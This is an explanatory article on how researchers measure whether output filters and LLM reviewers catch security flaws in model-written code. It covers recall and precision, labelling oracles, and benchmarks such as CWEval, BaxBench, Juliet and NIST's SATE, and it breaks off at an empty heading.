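# Measuring whether output filters on code-generating models catch vulnerabilities

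## What an output filter is and what it means for one to work

An output filter scans code that a language model has written and, if it finds a possible security flaw, blocks the code, flags it or sends it back for revision. It does not change the model itself. Companies attach these filters to chatbots, coding assistants inside editors, and agents that change software projects with little supervision. An output filter does the same job as the scanners that software firms already run on code from human programmers, and is often one of those scanners.

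A filter can be tested by giving it code with known flaws and counting how many it catches. That count depends heavily on who decided which programs were flawed. Using a filter can also eliminate most of the warnings it raises while leaving the finished software about as vulnerable as before.

### Why anyone scans model-written code

Models produce working code far more reliably than safe code. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, gave 32 models 119 small programming tasks in five languages and collected 100 attempts at each. They checked whether each program did its job, then ran it on an input designed to trigger a specific weakness. The prompts did not mention security. Among the newest flagship models in the study, between 13% (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol) and 28% (Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro) of all programs worked but failed the security test. These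 flaws are easy to miss because a developer who tries the code will notice nothing wrong.

In all seven model families, the newest flagship wrote more code that was both working and secure than the oldest one. But every family still produced some insecure code, and some upgrades reintroduced weaknesses that the previous version had avoided, so a developer cannot assume that a newer model's code doesn't need checking.

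Other published figures are much higher. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), a press release from a company that sells code scanners, reports a failure rate of about 44% on security tasks. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on model-written code, describes BaxBench, a benchmark of complete web back ends on which attacks succeeded against around half of the programs that worked correctly.

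Much of the spread comes from the choice of tasks. Veracode reports that models passed 63% of its security tests in Python and only 30% in Java. The type of flaw matters even more. *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (Underhill, 2026) reports that, in the same data, models passed about 83% of the tests for one common database flaw and about 15% of those for a common web-page flaw. The method of judging also matters. Santos de Moura and colleagues describe an earlier study of code from GitHub's Copilot assistant, in which an automatic scanner found the targeted weakness in 18% of samples and people reading the same samples found it in 74%, about four times as many.

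### Names for flaws

Security researchers sort flaws with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered public list of software weakness types that the American organisation MITRE maintains. For example, CWE-89 is SQL injection, in which text from a user ends up inside a database command, and CWE-79 is cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs a script that an attacker has planted in it.

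A separate register, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), lists specific vulnerabilities that people have found in particular products, whereas a CWE is a type of mistake. Newly generated code has no CVE entries of its own because nobody has released it yet, so tests of such code usually label its flaws by CWE.

GitHub scores the severity of a CWE by collecting the CVEs that belong to it, looking up each one's severity on a standard ten-point scale, and taking the 75th percentile (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026, *Security of LLM-generated Code*). In the paper's list, unsafe loading of untrusted data (CWE-502) scores 9.8 (critical) and cross-site scripting scores 6.1 (medium). These scores can determine whether a filter acts on what it finds.

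### Where a filter sits and what it does

Two kinds of tool scan the code. A static analyser is a program that looks for flaws in source code without running it. Static analysers that look for security flaws are often called SAST (static application security testing) tools. An LLM reviewer is a language model that reads code and reports vulnerabilities. An alert is a single report from either kind of tool that a piece of code may be vulnerable.

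The earliest place for a filter is inside the generation loop, before the user receives anything. Usually, the model finishes a program, a static analyser checks it, and the model revises the code in response to any alerts. This repeats until the analyser reports nothing or the process reaches a set limit. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that instead runs the analyser each time the model completes a line, provided the unfinished code is valid enough to analyse. On an alert, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the warning and a recommended fix to the prompt, and has the model continue from there. It does this at most five times per program.

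A filter can also run in the editor or the chat window. Meta's *CodeShield* is a static-analysis engine for model-written code that covers more than 50 CWEs. A company that puts *CodeShield* behind a chatbot can block an insecure response or add a warning to it. The tool also flags poor practices that an attacker couldn't directly exploit. This complicates scoring, because an alert about one may be correct and still count as a false alarm in a test that counts only exploitable flaws.

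Anthropic's *Catch security issues as Claude writes code* describes a plugin for its coding agent that checks for security issues at three points. A simple pattern match runs at every file edit. When the agent finishes a turn, a separate call to a Claude model, with no memory of writing the code, reviews everything that changed. When the agent commits the code (records the change in the project's history), another review also reads the surrounding files. The plugin sends the findings back to the agent as instructions to fix the problem. None of these checks blocks anything, and Anthropic tells users to treat the plugin as one layer of defence among several.

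The last common place for a filter is code review, when somebody proposes to merge a change into the main project (a "pull request"). According to GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026), the company now runs its static analyser, CodeQL, by default on code that the Copilot, Claude and OpenAI Codex agents write on its platform, and the agent tries to resolve any findings before it finalises the pull request. GitHub also offers Copilot code review, an LLM reviewer that comments on the proposed change and suggests edits.

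A project can go further and refuse the merge. GitHub's *Code scanning merge protection* explains how an administrator can block any change that sets off an alert of a chosen severity, with thresholds that include "Critical", "High or higher" and "Medium or higher". With the scores that Morkonda and colleagues list, a project set to "High or higher" would allow a merge that set off a cross-site scripting alert, even though the analyser had found the flaw. A test that counts every alert as a catch would therefore overrate this project's filter.

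### Scoring a filter: an invented example

To score a filter, a tester needs ground truth, which is the set of labels that mark which test programs are vulnerable. The oracle is whatever supplies those labels, and its mistakes affect every score below. It can be a person reading the code, a security test, a working exploit or another language model acting as judge. In a single study, Lunghi and colleagues used security tests for one set of tasks, live attacks on a running server for another, and an LLM judge for a third.

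In an invented example, a model writes 1,000 programs, and a perfect oracle labels 400 of them vulnerable and 600 safe. A filter flags 200 of the vulnerable programs and 60 of the safe ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Safe | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all programs that are vulnerable, which here is 400 out of 1,000, or 40%. It describes the code and would be the same without the filter.

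Recall is the share of vulnerable programs that the filter flags, which here is 200 out of 400, or 50%. Precision is the share of flagged programs that are vulnerable, which here is 200 out of 260, or 77%.

The false-alarm rate is the share of safe programs that the filter flags by mistake, which in this example is 60 out of 600, or 10%. Some writers use the same phrase for the share of alerts that are wrong, which here is 60 out of 260, or 23%. Because the same 60 mistakes can be reported as either 10% or 23%, it helps to check which rate a vendor or paper is quoting.

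Of the 740 programs that passed the filter, 200 (27%) are vulnerable. The filter caught half of the vulnerable programs, but their share fell by less than half, from 40% to 27%. This is mainly because removing 200 vulnerable programs also reduced the total, and partly because the filter removed 60 safe programs as well. A user who assumed that every program without an alert was safe would be wrong more than a quarter of the time.

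### Three different questions

People often confuse three questions about these tools: how secure the model's code is, how well the filter detects flaws, and how much safer the shipped software becomes. In the example, the 40% base rate measures the security of the code, and recall and precision together measure the quality of detection. The safety of the shipped software can't be determined from the table without specifying what happens to the 260 flagged programs.

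Using a static analyser as the oracle confuses how secure the code is with how well the analyser detects vulnerabilities. In the invented example, counting alerts would suggest that 26% of the code was vulnerable, when the true figure is 40%. A count can also be right by accident. In Firouzi and Ghafari's *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), trained reviewers labelled 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o, an older model, each for the one weakness its task was designed to provoke. The reviewers judged 61% of the programs secure, and Semgrep, a widely used static analyser, passed 60%. The totals nearly match, but Semgrep and the reviewers may not have passed the same programs.

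However, Semgrep's results matched the reviewers' on only 65% of individual programs. A tool that never raised an alert would have matched them on 61%. Semgrep missed many vulnerable programs and flagged a similar number of safe ones, so the two kinds of error cancelled out in the total. That total was a fair estimate of how secure the code was overall, but Semgrep would have been a poor guide to which programs needed fixing.

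The safety of shipped software also depends on what happens after a filter flags a program. The invented filter has a recall of 50% in each of the following three cases, but the share of delivered programs that are vulnerable differs. If the filter blocks every flagged program and the developer keeps asking until something passes, about 27% of the delivered programs will be vulnerable, assuming that new attempts resemble the old ones. If it sends flagged programs back for revision, and the model repairs half of the 200 vulnerable ones without adding vulnerabilities to the rest, 300 of the 1,000 delivered programs will be vulnerable, or 30%. If it only warns, and the developer ignores the warnings, the figure stays at 40%.

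An experiment by Lunghi and colleagues shows that code from real models can pass a static analyser more often without a matching gain in security. On 73 Python tasks chosen because static analysers tend to flag the solutions, they compared unguided generation with several methods that use the analyser's alerts to steer or revise the code. The share of programs that worked and raised no alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the share that worked and were secure according to the oracle rose significantly in only 2.

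With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the line-by-line method raised the share of working, alert-free programs from 10% to 57%. The share of working, secure programs also rose, from 52.5% to 64.4%, but that gain was only about a quarter as large. With Qwen2.5-72B, the alert-free share rose from 19% to 44%, but the working, secure share fell from 35% to 31% because many of the revised programs stopped working.

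With 73 tasks, a modest gain could easily fail to reach significance, so the alerts may still have helped in the ten comparisons out of 12 that showed no significant gain. The oracle was an LLM judge, which agreed with each of two human experts on roughly three quarters of a sample of 50 programs, while the experts agreed with each other on only two thirds. When DeepSeek-V4.1-flash criticised and rewrote its own code without the analyser, it reached 63.5%, almost the same as with the analyser's help. So even where the software did become safer, much of the gain may have come from giving the model another try.

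When a filter only warns, the outcome depends on how the developer responds. The evidence on how developers fare with coding assistants in general is mixed. Morkonda and colleagues cite one user study in which people with an assistant were more likely to write insecure code than people without one, and another, on low-level tasks in C, that found no significant difference. Neither study measured the effect of a filter. To measure the effect of a warning, a researcher would have to follow the flagged code into the finished program and check whether the flaw was still there.

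## How a filter reaches its verdict

Most output filters work in five steps. They extract the code from the model's reply, parse it, compare it with a set of rules, discard alerts below a severity threshold, and act on the alerts that remain. A vulnerability can be missed at any of these steps, and in each case the filter reports no alert, just as it does for safe code.

Suppose that a user asks a chatbot for a page that looks up customers by name, and the reply contains this Python code:

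```python
import sqlite3
from flask import request

def find_customer():
    name = request.args["name"]
    query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    db = sqlite3.connect("shop.db")
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

Flask is a Python library for building websites, and `request.args` holds text that a visitor has sent. The function pastes that text into a database command and runs it. A visitor who types a quotation mark followed by more SQL can change what the command does, so the function is vulnerable to SQL injection (CWE-89). The usual fix is to send the visitor's text to the database separately from the command, so that the database treats it only as data.

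### Where a vulnerability can get lost

A chatbot's reply mixes code with explanation, so the filter first has to find the code and identify its language. If it gets the language wrong, it applies the wrong rules. If the reply splits the program into two blocks and the filter scans each one separately, the line that reads the visitor's text may end up in a different scan from the database call. The extracted code may also be incomplete. *Secure Coding with AI* (2025) describes a test of four static analysers on snippets from ChatGPT conversations, with each snippet in its own file. Many snippets wouldn't compile because they had syntax errors or missing content.

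Next, a parser turns the text into a syntax tree, a representation of the code's structure. The tree records, for example, that `query` consists of three strings joined together. Tools that depend on the tree can't apply their rules to code that doesn't parse. The pipeline for Python code in *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) therefore runs each program through Python's own parser and tries once more if that fails.

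Some tools continue after a parsing problem and still report success. For *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) ran three static analysers on 20,000 vulnerable and repaired versions of C and C++ code from open-source projects. Every Semgrep run reported success, but about 79% of the cases produced messages about parsing problems or timeouts. Such a message doesn't prove that Semgrep skipped the vulnerable line, and short snippets may cause fewer of these problems than large C files. But a tester who checks only the success status will count some partly analysed code as clean.

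At the matching step, the filter may have no rule for the flaw. Tang and colleagues used a set of CodeQL queries from 2021 that had no query for "use after free", in which a program uses memory it has already released, but the 2024 set had one. Two tests of CodeQL can therefore test different detectors if they use different query sets.

The severity threshold then removes some of the alerts. In the same study, only Semgrep alerts rated "warning" or higher counted towards the verdict, so 109 of the 170 rules could match a program without affecting its result.

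Finally, the filter acts on its verdict, and if it sends the code back for revision, the revised program needs another scan because the model may remove one flaw and add another. When Surikov had four Claude models revise their own code, the static analysers reported a new type of finding in between 15% and 22% of the revisions. These findings were alerts, not confirmed vulnerabilities, but a filter that scanned only the first draft would not have raised them.

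### Matching text, structure and data flow

The simplest kind of rule is a regular expression, a pattern of characters. A filter could look for the word "SELECT" followed on the same line by a quotation mark and a plus sign. Matching is fast and works even on code that doesn't parse. But the same characters might appear in a comment, and a match doesn't show that the string reaches a database.

Bandit, an open-source analyser for Python, instead builds a syntax tree for each file and runs a set of checks on the tree's nodes, according to the README from its developer group, PyCQA. Its check for SQL injection, B608, looks for strings that resemble SQL and that the program assembles from parts. It would flag the line that creates `query` even if `name` were a fixed value that no visitor could change, because the check doesn't trace where the value came from.

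Bandit allows for this uncertainty by giving such alerts low confidence by default. According to a copy of its source code on GitHub, it raises the confidence to medium if the program builds the string directly inside a call to `execute`. The example builds the string earlier, so a filter set to ignore low-confidence alerts would discard this alert even though it is correct.

Semgrep also compares code with structural patterns, but its users can write rules that resemble the code they want to find. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) describes Semgrep rules as templates with placeholders, plus clauses that exclude matches in common safe contexts. A rule for the example might match any `execute` call whose argument is a string joined to a variable. Semgrep can also identify some variables that always hold a fixed value, and its "taint" rules can track data within a file. Of the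 170 rules that Tang and colleagues used, 29 were taint rules.

Taint analysis starts from a source, where untrusted data enters the program, and follows the data towards a sink, an operation that is dangerous if an attacker controls its input. In the example, the source is `request.args` and the sink is `db.execute`. The analysis follows the visitor's text into `name`, then into the string `query`, and finally into the database call. If the data passes through a recognised safeguard (a "sanitiser") on the way, the analysis normally stops following it and raises no alert.

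CodeQL, which is built for this kind of analysis, converts a program into a database of its functions, variables, calls and the connections between them, and then runs queries on it. In the example, a query can establish that a visitor's text reaches the database command. If `name` held a fixed value, no such path would exist, and CodeQL could avoid Bandit's false alarm. GitHub's *CodeQL documentation* distinguishes local data flow, within one function, from global data flow, across the whole program. Global analysis takes more time and computing power, but the example needs only local analysis because the source and the sink are in the same function.

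Models often return less than that. A developer working on an existing project might ask for a single function and get this:

```python
def find_customer(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

Bandit would still flag the line that builds the query. A data-flow query, however, can't identify the source, because the value of `name` comes from the code that calls the function, and the filter doesn't have that file. The value could be a visitor's text or a fixed string. The analyser may not recognise the sink either, because the fragment doesn't show what kind of object `db` is. Without a known source and sink, the analyser has no path to report, although the function may be exploitable once the developer pastes it into the project. The filter could treat every argument as untrusted, but it would then also flag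 functions that only receive safe values.

| Method | Works on | Complete example | Function on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expression | Characters | Can flag the line that builds the query | Same result |
| Bandit | Syntax tree of one file | Flags that line with low confidence | Same result |
| Semgrep | Syntax tree, with some data flow inside a file | A taint rule can link the visitor's text to the database call | A structural rule can still match; a taint rule has no known source |
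| CodeQL | Database of the program | Can trace the visitor's text to the database call | Usually no path to report |

CodeQL can miss vulnerabilities even when it has the whole project. Tweag (2025), a software company, points out that CodeQL doesn't inspect the source code of the libraries a project uses and relies on separate descriptions of what they do. In Tweag's example, data from a web request reached a function in the library `sarge` that runs system commands, but CodeQL raised no alert because it had no description of `sarge`. Isolated fragments of C and C++ are also harder to analyze, because one of CodeQL's methods for these languages monitors the compiler as it builds the project, and a fragment usually won't build.

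### CodeShield's two tiers

Meta designed *CodeShield* to run quickly and to work on code fragments. Its rules come from the Insecure Code Detector, a library that *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) introduced with about 189 patterns for 50 CWEs in eight programming languages. The rules include regular expressions, Semgrep rules and queries for weggli, a pattern-matching tool for C and C++. The detector can handle code that is incomplete or doesn't parse.

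The library's focus on insecure practices makes it suitable for checking code fragments. For example, a rule against an outdated hash function can match a single line without information about the rest of the project. But the library's 189 patterns are spread over eight languages, an average of about 24 per language, so most languages can't have had a separate pattern for each of the 50 CWEs. Some of the missing patterns are harmless, since certain weaknesses don't occur in every language.

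*CodeShield* applies its rules in two tiers to avoid slowing down every reply. The first tier does lightweight pattern matching and static analysis in under 100 milliseconds. If it flags a possible problem, the second tier runs a more thorough static analysis, which takes about 300 milliseconds on average. Meta reports that in its production systems the first tier fully handles about 90% of inputs, typically in under 70 milliseconds overall. The other 10% can take more than 300 milliseconds.

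Meta's 2024 README for *CodeShield* gives a better speed figure, with about 99% of requests finishing within 70 milliseconds. Neither document explains the difference. The share depends on what users ask for and which rules are active, so neither figure will necessarily hold for another company's traffic.

By Meta's description, the second tier checks only code that the first tier has flagged, so it can dismiss a false alarm but can't find a vulnerability that the first tier missed. The filter's recall is therefore the first tier's recall multiplied by the share of those catches that the second tier keeps. If the first tier flags 70 of 100 vulnerable programs and the second confirms 63 of them, the filter's recall is 63%, and a perfect second tier would raise it only to 70%.

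The 90% figure also limits recall. If only 10% of inputs reach the second tier, the filter can flag at most 10% of all inputs. If 20% of inputs were vulnerable, recall could be no higher than 50%, however good the second tier was. The limit wouldn't matter if only 5% were vulnerable. Meta's documentation gives no base rate for its production traffic, so outsiders can't tell how close the filter comes to the limit. Meta published a recall of 79% for the Insecure Code Detector in 2023, before *CodeShield* came out, so that figure may not apply to the two-tier filter.

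A rule can also work on its own and fail inside the filter. In *Issues with testing env(input) and Pythonic SQLi*, GitHub user njmennona reported that *CodeShield* let through SQL injection samples from its own rule library. Semgrep caught them all when the user ran it directly with the corresponding rule. A first-tier miss or a faulty installation could explain this, but the report doesn't establish the cause. To learn what a filter catches in use, a tester has to run the whole filter, not just its rules.

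*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), a later paper from Meta, calls *CodeShield* "not a panacea" and recommends further analysis, including tests that run the code, before software ships.

### How LLM reviewers work

Even when an analyser traces data from source to sink, it may not tell whether a safeguard along the way works. OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) gives the example of a website that checks a redirect address against an approved list before decoding it. An analyser can find the check, but it usually can't determine whether the check still holds for the decoded address. Other flaws, such as a missing permission check, involve no dangerous operation. OpenAI has a competing product to promote, but the article recommends static analysers for simple source-to-sink flaws and for known patterns at scale.

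That product, called Codex Security, launched in 2026, as did Anthropic's Claude Security. Both are LLM reviewers that work on whole repositories. The reviewer first writes a threat model, which describes where an attacker could get in and which parts of the system matter most. Users can correct the threat model. The reviewer then reads the code and looks for ways an attack could succeed. With the single-function version of `find_customer`, a reviewer with access to the repository can look up which code calls the function and whether `name` comes from a visitor.

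Both products check their findings before reporting them. In Anthropic's *Claude Security*, the model tries to prove or disprove each finding, then assigns it a severity and a confidence rating. According to OpenAI's *Codex Security*, that product tries to reproduce a suspected vulnerability in an isolated environment. The model may extract a small piece of the program and run it on many generated inputs, or use a mathematical solver to work out which values a check lets through. These checks can remove false alarms. But as with *CodeShield*'s second tier, they don't add vulnerabilities that the first reading missed, and they may drop a real one that is hard to reproduce.

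Severity also depends on how exploitable the flaw is in the particular project, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, whereas a static analyser gives each rule a fixed rating. SQL injection behind a login is "High" if the attacker can read and change data, but "Medium" if it exposes only a few non-sensitive fields. A mistake in the threat model could therefore push a serious flaw below a filter's threshold. Once a user dismisses a finding, it doesn't reappear in later scans, so a mistaken dismissal can also hide a real flaw.

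These reviewers are far too slow to check a chatbot's reply before the user sees it. Anthropic says the first scan of a project takes from several minutes to hours, depending on the project's size. Later scans cover new changes, so the product is better suited to code review.

Some systems combine the two kinds of tool. OpenAI's *Combining security scanners with the Agents SDK* (2026) describes a workflow in which Semgrep and Bandit scan the code first and LLM agents then investigate each finding. Codex Security doesn't start with a scan, partly because OpenAI sees a risk that a list of alerts will steer the model towards places the analyser has already covered. In the combined workflow, the agents may never examine a flaw that neither scanner flags.

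### Different verdicts on the same code

A static analyser with fixed rules will normally produce the same alerts each time it scans the same code, but an LLM reviewer may not. Language models usually choose each piece of their output partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) explains that results can vary even at temperature zero, because of small numerical effects and the way servers batch requests. A reviewer that works as an agent also chooses which files to open, so a small early difference can lead it to examine a different part of the project. Anthropic describes Claude Security's scans as "stochastic by design" and presents this as a trade-off for deeper analysis.

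In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) measured how often six models give the same result when a test is repeated. They gave each model four WordPress plugins, each with a known vulnerability, and five prompts, and ran each of the 20 combinations of plugin and prompt three times. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same result all three times in 95% of the combinations, Codex with GPT-5.4 in 85%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 75%, and the two Qwen models in 50%. A model that misses the same vulnerability all three times also counts as consistent, and Gemini, the most consistent model, also had the most vulnerabilities that it never found.

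A stable total can hide these changes. Qwen 3.5 found the known vulnerability in 7 of the 20 combinations in every run, but its result changed between runs for 10 of the 20. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* reports a similar pattern for tools that scan add-ons for AI agents. Most of the overall scores barely changed over three runs, but on one set of malicious add-ons, two of the tools changed their verdicts on 57% and 64% of the items. These percentages may not apply to output filters, which check code snippets rather than add-ons.

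Repeating a scan turns up more findings. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical runs of an LLM-based detector on Pillow, an image-processing library. Every run started from the same list of suspicious places, and almost all of the variation came from the model changing its verdict on them. On average, three runs together found about 76% of what all ten runs found combined, and five runs found about 86%. A team could run a reviewer several times and act on anything it reports at least once, but this would also collect the false alarms from every run.

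Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, had five configurations of Claude each scan ten small JavaScript projects five times, and compared the findings that recurred with those that didn't. They work for Snyk, which sells a static analyser, and used that analyser's findings as the reference. Of the 158 findings that matched the reference, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that did not match, 80 appeared only once. Part of this difference comes from the matching rules. A finding outside the reference had to recur at the same line to count as the same one, while a match with the reference only required the same type of vulnerability.

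A finding that appears every time can still be wrong. In one project, Claude reported SQL injection in all 25 runs, but the function printed the database command without running it. In another project, Claude again reported SQL injection in all 25 runs. The scoring counted this as an extra finding because Snyk's analyser hadn't reported it, but Tal and colleagues concluded that Claude was probably right and that their own product had missed a real flaw.

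## Building a test set whose vulnerabilities are known

The scores in the invented example relied on a perfect oracle, which no real test has. Testers get their labels from five main sources: programs written to contain a flaw, records of vulnerabilities in released software, tests that attack the program, people who read the code, and language models that read it. Each source produces its own kind of labeling error, and these errors affect the filter's score.

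Many researchers instead let a static analyser decide which code is vulnerable. Firouzi and Ghafari surveyed nine papers from 2025 on secure code generation and found that eight used static analysers to evaluate the code, while only five had people inspect it. This can't work for testing a filter, because an analyser's results will always match labels it supplied itself. Those labels are also unreliable. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes a CodeQL rule meant to detect faulty checks of web addresses. The rule caught two vulnerable functions, missed two others that differed only slightly, and flagged a secure one.

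### Programs written to contain a flaw

Writing a flaw on purpose is the simplest way to know where it is. Juliet, a test suite distributed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contains tens of thousands of small programs. Each test case has one flaw of a named CWE type and one or more safe versions of the same code. The makers generated most of the cases from templates, so adding another case takes almost no work once a template exists. The templates put the same flaw in a plain sequence of lines, inside a loop or a condition, and in code that passes the data through several functions.

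The OWASP Benchmark, from a non-profit organisation that works on web security, is a complete web application in Java. Version 1.2 has about 2,740 test cases, down from more than 20,000 in earlier versions. Each case handles one kind of web request and contains either one real vulnerability or safe code that resembles one. An accompanying file lists which cases are vulnerable.

Both suites contain a far higher proportion of vulnerable code than ordinary software does, so crude tools score better on them than they would on real projects. A presentation by CAS, the centre at the US National Security Agency that created Juliet, describes a hypothetical tool that works like grep, a program that searches for text. If the tool flags every use of a risky function, it finds every flaw and has a recall of 100%. Its precision is 50%, because the suite has only one or two safe cases for each flaw. In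 a real project, the same function might have hundreds of safe uses for every dangerous one, and nearly all the alerts would be wrong.

CAS therefore also counts "discriminations". A tool gets one for a test case only if it reports the flaw and raises no false alarm on the safe versions, so the grep-like tool would get none.

Even labels that come from the design of the code can be wrong. One part of a NIST exercise that ended in 2023 was for analysers that aim to make no mistakes on certain types of flaw. According to the *SATE VI Report* (Delaitre, Black and colleagues, 2023), this part revealed new errors in Juliet 1.3 and in its manifest, the file that lists the flaws.

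### Vulnerabilities in released software

If researchers can link a CVE record to the change that fixed the flaw, they can label the version before the change "vulnerable" and the version after it "safe". Such pairs are useful because a filter that flags both versions has probably reacted to something other than the flaw.

Linking vulnerability records to their fixes takes most of the work and causes most of the mistakes. A developer who repairs a flaw may also tidy up neighbouring functions in the same change, and a script that labels every changed function as vulnerable will mislabel those. The label "safe" is even less reliable, because it means only that one flaw was fixed, and the repaired version may contain others that nobody has found.

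CVE records also leave out the flaws that developers caught before release. If a project already used a static analyser, its developers probably fixed the flaws that the analyser can detect before anyone could record them. A test on the flaws that remain would make the analyser look worse than it is.

Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *RiskyPy*, name two further problems with mining old projects for test cases. The supply of recorded vulnerabilities is limited, and a language model may have seen them during training.

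### How NIST combined several kinds of test case

Since the 2000s, NIST has run Static Analysis Tool Expositions (SATE), in which the makers of static analysers run their tools on programs supplied by NIST and submit the reports for analysis. The organisers want test cases that resemble real software, contain enough flaws for meaningful statistics, and have flaws whose locations are known.

For the fifth exposition, as *Improving Software Assurance through Static Analysis Tool Expositions* describes, they used three types of test case because no single type had all three properties. Delaitre (2019), in *Bug Injection in SATE VI*, presents the same three types, which compare as follows:

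| Type of test case | Resembles real software | Enough flaws for statistics | Known ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production software | Yes | Yes | No |
| Software with CVE records | Yes | No | Yes |
| Synthetic suites | No | Yes | Yes |

Researchers can estimate precision on production software by checking a sample of alerts by hand, but they can't calculate recall because they don't know about the flaws that no tool reported.

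For the sixth exposition, which ran from 2018 to 2023, the organisers tried to get all three properties at once by adding flaws to real programs. They collected existing bugs from bug trackers and the National Vulnerability Database, which the US government maintains, then injected more by hand and with automated tools. Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, and DSpace, which manages digital archives, contained both existing and injected bugs. In the database program SQLite, automated tools injected most of the added bugs.

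The programs with both injected and existing bugs showed that the injected ones were not realistic enough. Delaitre and colleagues report that tools found the two kinds at different rates, whatever the test case. Recall on injected bugs is therefore a poor guide to recall on bugs that people or models write by accident. The tools also found simple bugs more readily than complex ones, so the mix of bugs in the test set affects the score too.

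Delaitre and colleagues advise anyone choosing a tool to try it on their own code first. For an output filter, that is the code a model writes in response to users' requests, and none of NIST's sources supplies it. Researchers usually get such code by having models write programs for a set of programming tasks, then labeling the results.

### Tests that attack the program

A security test for the `find_customer` function could pass in a name that contains SQL and check whether the function returns customers it shouldn't. The result doesn't depend on how the model wrote the function, whereas fixed rules tend to fail because the same function can be written in many ways.

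Peng and colleagues used the CWE and CodeQL documentation to design the 119 tasks in CWEval, which Santos de Moura and colleagues later gave to 32 models. The tasks cover 31 CWEs and avoid outside libraries where possible. The security tests check more than a function's return value. Some set a time limit to catch inputs that make the program run too long. For memory errors in C, the tester compiles the program with a tool that reports any access outside the permitted memory.

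Each task also comes with one secure solution, which must pass every test, and at least one insecure solution, which must perform the task but fail a security test. Together they show that a programmer could plausibly make the mistake and could also avoid it without losing any required function.

Writing such tests takes a lot of skilled work, and Peng and colleagues say that limited staff kept the set small. Once written, the tests take little work to use. After making three minor fixes to them, Santos de Moura and colleagues labelled about 380,000 programs this way, far more than anyone could read.

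Tests can also rely on a debatable idea of security. *Toward Secure Code Generation* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes SecEvalPlus, a set of 140 Python tasks written by eight graduate students in software engineering. The students started from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses, dropped eight that are uncommon in Python, and merged four about logins and permissions into one. They wrote ten tasks for each of the remaining 14 types. On average, a task has about four functional tests and five security tests.

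SecEvalPlus requires a program to reject bad input by raising an exception, Python's way of signalling an error. One task calls for a function that lists the files in a directory. If a hostile user adds a shell command to the directory's name, the function must raise an exception. A function that treated the whole text as the name of a nonexistent directory and returned an empty list would do no harm but would still fail.

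The tests for this task also require an exception when the name is empty or isn't text. The students classed such negative cases as security tests. The requirement is fair because the task description calls for an exception when the job can't be completed. But a program can be labeled insecure for mishandling bad input even if no attacker could exploit it. Lunghi and colleagues found that between 62% and 87% of the working programs that three models wrote for SecEvalPlus failed at least one security test. A filter that looks only for exploitable flaws would pass some of these programs, which would lower its measured recall.

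*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter standard, a successful attack on a running server. The benchmark specifies 28 web applications, such as a forum and a calculator, and a model has to build each one once in each of 14 programming frameworks, which makes 392 tasks. The testers run the finished application in an isolated container and attack it. Most of the exploits use only the web interface in the specification, so they work whichever framework the model used. For some flaws, the testers also check what the application leaves behind, such as badly protected passwords in its database.

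Security experts wrote BaxBench's first exploits for vulnerabilities they suspected. They then examined solutions from GPT-4o and human programmers, both manually and with Snyk's static analyser, and extended the exploits. Snyk's analyser may therefore have a small advantage on BaxBench, because the experts were more likely to write exploits for flaws it had detected.

### What a failed exploit means

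A successful exploit proves that a program is vulnerable, but exploits can also fail on vulnerable programs. The experts may not have thought of the attack that would work, or the tests may never reach the flawed code. Vero and colleagues therefore treat the share of programs that resist their exploits as an upper bound on the share that are secure.

BaxBench acknowledges that static analysis can in theory consider every path through a program while tests can't, but argues that this matters less for its benchmark because the exploits follow from the specification and target the attacks that a deployed application would face. That is a reasonable defence for comparing models, since they all face the same exploits. It works less well for scoring a filter, because a correct alert about a flaw that no exploit covers will count as a false alarm.

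The invented example shows how large the effect can be. The filter flags 260 of the 1,000 programs, including 200 of the 400 vulnerable ones. Suppose that the oracle is now a set of exploits that succeed against only 300 of the 400. The scores depend on which 100 vulnerable programs the exploits miss:

| Vulnerable programs that the exploits miss | Measured recall | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|
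| 100 that the filter also missed | 67% | 77% |
| 50 that it missed and 50 that it flagged | 50% | 58% |
| 100 that it flagged | 33% | 38% |

The true figures are 50% and 77%. Vulnerabilities that the exploits miss can only lower the measured precision, but they can raise or lower the measured recall. The first row is the most worrying for a buyer. If the filter misses the same vulnerabilities as the exploits, it looks better than it is, and the results give no sign of this.

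An exploit can also fail because the program is broken. When Lunghi and colleagues used their line-by-line method with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on BaxBench's single-file Python tasks, the share of applications they could exploit fell from 32% to 22%. But many of the revised servers no longer accepted connections from outside, so the exploits couldn't reach them. The share of applications that worked and resisted attack also fell, from 39% to 29%.

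### People who read the code

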